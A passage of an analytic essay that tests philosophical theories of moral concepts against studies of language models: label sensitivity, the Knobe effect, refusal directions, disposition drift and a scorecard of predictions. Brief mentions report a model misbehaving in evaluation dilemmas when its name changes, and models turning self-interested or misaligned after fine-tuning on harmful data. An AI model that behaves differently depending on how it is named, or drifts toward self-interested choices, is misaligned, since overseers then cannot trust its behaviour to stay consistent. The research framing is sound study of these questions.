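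Some of the variation resembles Kitcher's account, in which a word can refer differently in different contexts. Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to misbehave in one of the dilemmas when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". Kitcher's account also predicts stable verdicts within each kind of context, but the evidence goes against this prediction. Changing the options' labels should not affect what "wrong" refers to, yet Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that language models could change their moral judgments when the labels were "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2".

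### Intention, outcome and punishment

No published study seems to give language models stories like Jack's and Cliff's, ask separately about wrongness and punishment, and repeat the questions as training continues. Several studies come close to parts of this. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) asked GPT-4 and Claude 2 about people who cause harm as a means to an end or as a side effect. Both models judged the harm more intentional and less permissible when it was a means. So even these older models connected wrongness with intention, but harm occurred in every story.

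*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tested whether outcomes affect LLMs' judgments of intention. People tend to say that someone caused a bad side effect intentionally but a good one unintentionally, which philosophers call the Knobe effect. In one of the paper's 80 scenarios, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing it will kill babies and not caring. In others, the side effect is good. The table shows how much more intentional the models rated bad side effects than good ones, on a scale from 0 to 10.

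| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

For comparison, the gap was 3.15 in a study of 22 people. Further training made the models mix outcome with intention more, whereas the developmental account predicts that they will learn to separate the two. This is not a fair test of that account, because fine-tuning teaches models to answer as people would like, and people show the same effect. Models without fine-tuning may also be poor at answering questions on a numerical scale, which could hide a gap.

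When Raimondi and colleagues replaced the activity in a single layer with activity from the original model, the gap almost vanished in the three models they tried. They describe this as a precise repair with little loss of ability. But Mistral's score on a truthfulness test fell by about 10 percentage points, so the change seems to have removed more than that one bias.

The Knobe effect also complicates the experiment with Jack. Kupfer and colleagues (2026) note in *Mental states* that people judge wrongness mainly by mental states but may infer those states from outcomes. A model might condemn Jack because it counts the damage itself against him, or because it infers from the broken mirror that he was aiming at the mirror. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to ask the model what Jack intended as well as whether he did wrong.

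The closest evidence on punishment comes from *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, in which language models that agreed with people about patients' responsibility were much less willing to say the patients were at fault. Both people and models held patients less responsible if they had stopped the behaviour after their diagnosis. These judgments evidently don't all rise and fall together, which is some evidence against Kuhn's prediction about linked concepts. But the models may have learned to be generally cautious about blaming patients, and the study did not vary intention and outcome separately. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asked models about wrongness and punishment separately but combined the answers into one score for condemnation. That score rose with perceived harm, but we can't tell from it whether harm affected one of the two judgments more.

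### What happens to old features?

Moral features seem to exist before developers train a model to be an assistant. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found separate directions for five kinds of moral concern in models that had only learned to predict text. Later training changed how strongly the models separated these directions but did not create them. This looks more like changing the weight of existing concepts than constructing new ones.

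The directions can also change during training. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the direction associated with refusing harmful requests as three models received further training on ordinary instructions. This direction turned steadily, with the largest shift early on. As with features in general, a change in direction does not necessarily mean that the feature now responds to different things.

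Networks can also keep old directions alongside new ones. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) identified refusal directions at different stages of training and tested them in the finished models. In each of three models, adding any one of four to six of these directions made the model refuse many harmless requests. This resembles the survival of intuitive theories in adults, but the training method was designed to give models several ways of refusing, so the result doesn't show that networks usually keep old directions.

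The developmental account predicts that an old verdict will return when a network can't reason at length. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) partially tests this by fine-tuning a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on data with different proportions of harmful examples. When the model reasoned before answering, its tendency to make self-interested choices did not detectably change until more than 75% of the examples were harmful. At 90%, it rose by about 9 percentage points. Without reasoning, the tendency changed steadily as the proportion of harmful examples increased.

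Two dispositions therefore seem to have coexisted in the model, as they do in adults who hesitate over whether plants are alive. Adults return to the older answer when they have to hurry, but the model showed the newer disposition when it answered without reasoning and returned to the older one when it reasoned. Reasoning may favour whichever disposition the model learned more thoroughly.

### How the predictions score

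The table scores each prediction by the closest evidence available. "Untested" means that no result bears on it directly.

| Account | Prediction | Closest evidence | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | The more prominent property gets more weight | Choice of colour over shape in a maze | Weakly supported |
| Kuhn | How a network learned a standard decides new cases | Different reasons for the same preferences led to different values | Supported for preferences, untested for wrongness |
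| Kuhn | Blame, excuse and punishment shift together | Narrow training changed many behaviours unevenly, and models separated responsibility from fault | Untested, with indirect evidence on both sides |
| Causal theories | Verdicts come to follow the source of the labels | True of coins, but training on Claude's dilemmas did not improve separate audits | Supported in games, contradicted in the audits |
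| Kitcher | Verdicts vary with context | Different answers about "Claude" and "you" | Supported |
| Kitcher | Verdicts are stable within a context | Judgments changed with the labels of the options | Contradicted |
| Developmental accounts | Intention and outcome first mix, then separate | Fine-tuning increased the Knobe effect | Untested |
| Developmental accounts | Wrongness limits punishment | None | Untested |
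| Developmental accounts | The old verdict returns under load | The newer disposition appeared without reasoning | Contradicted in one similar case |
| Inseparable thick concepts | A descriptive program fails on new kinds of case | None | Untested |

Kuhn's account fits best, mainly because of its prediction about how networks learn. In the experiments on reasons, models that had read different material but seen much the same examples, or at least much the same actions in them, handled new cases differently. No other account has comparable support from an experiment with language models. But that prediction is also the part of Kuhn's account that is easiest to explain without him, since a network learns from everything it reads.

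His more distinctive claim is that concepts form a structure and change together. On this point, diSessa's view that people combine many small ideas differently in different situations fits at least as well. If diSessa is right, we would expect misalignment to spread further to similar questions than to dissimilar ones, to depend on the format of the training data, and to produce a different mixture of behaviours in each model. If a network instead had one connected theory of wrongness, it should make no difference whether its bad medical advice came as prose or as code.
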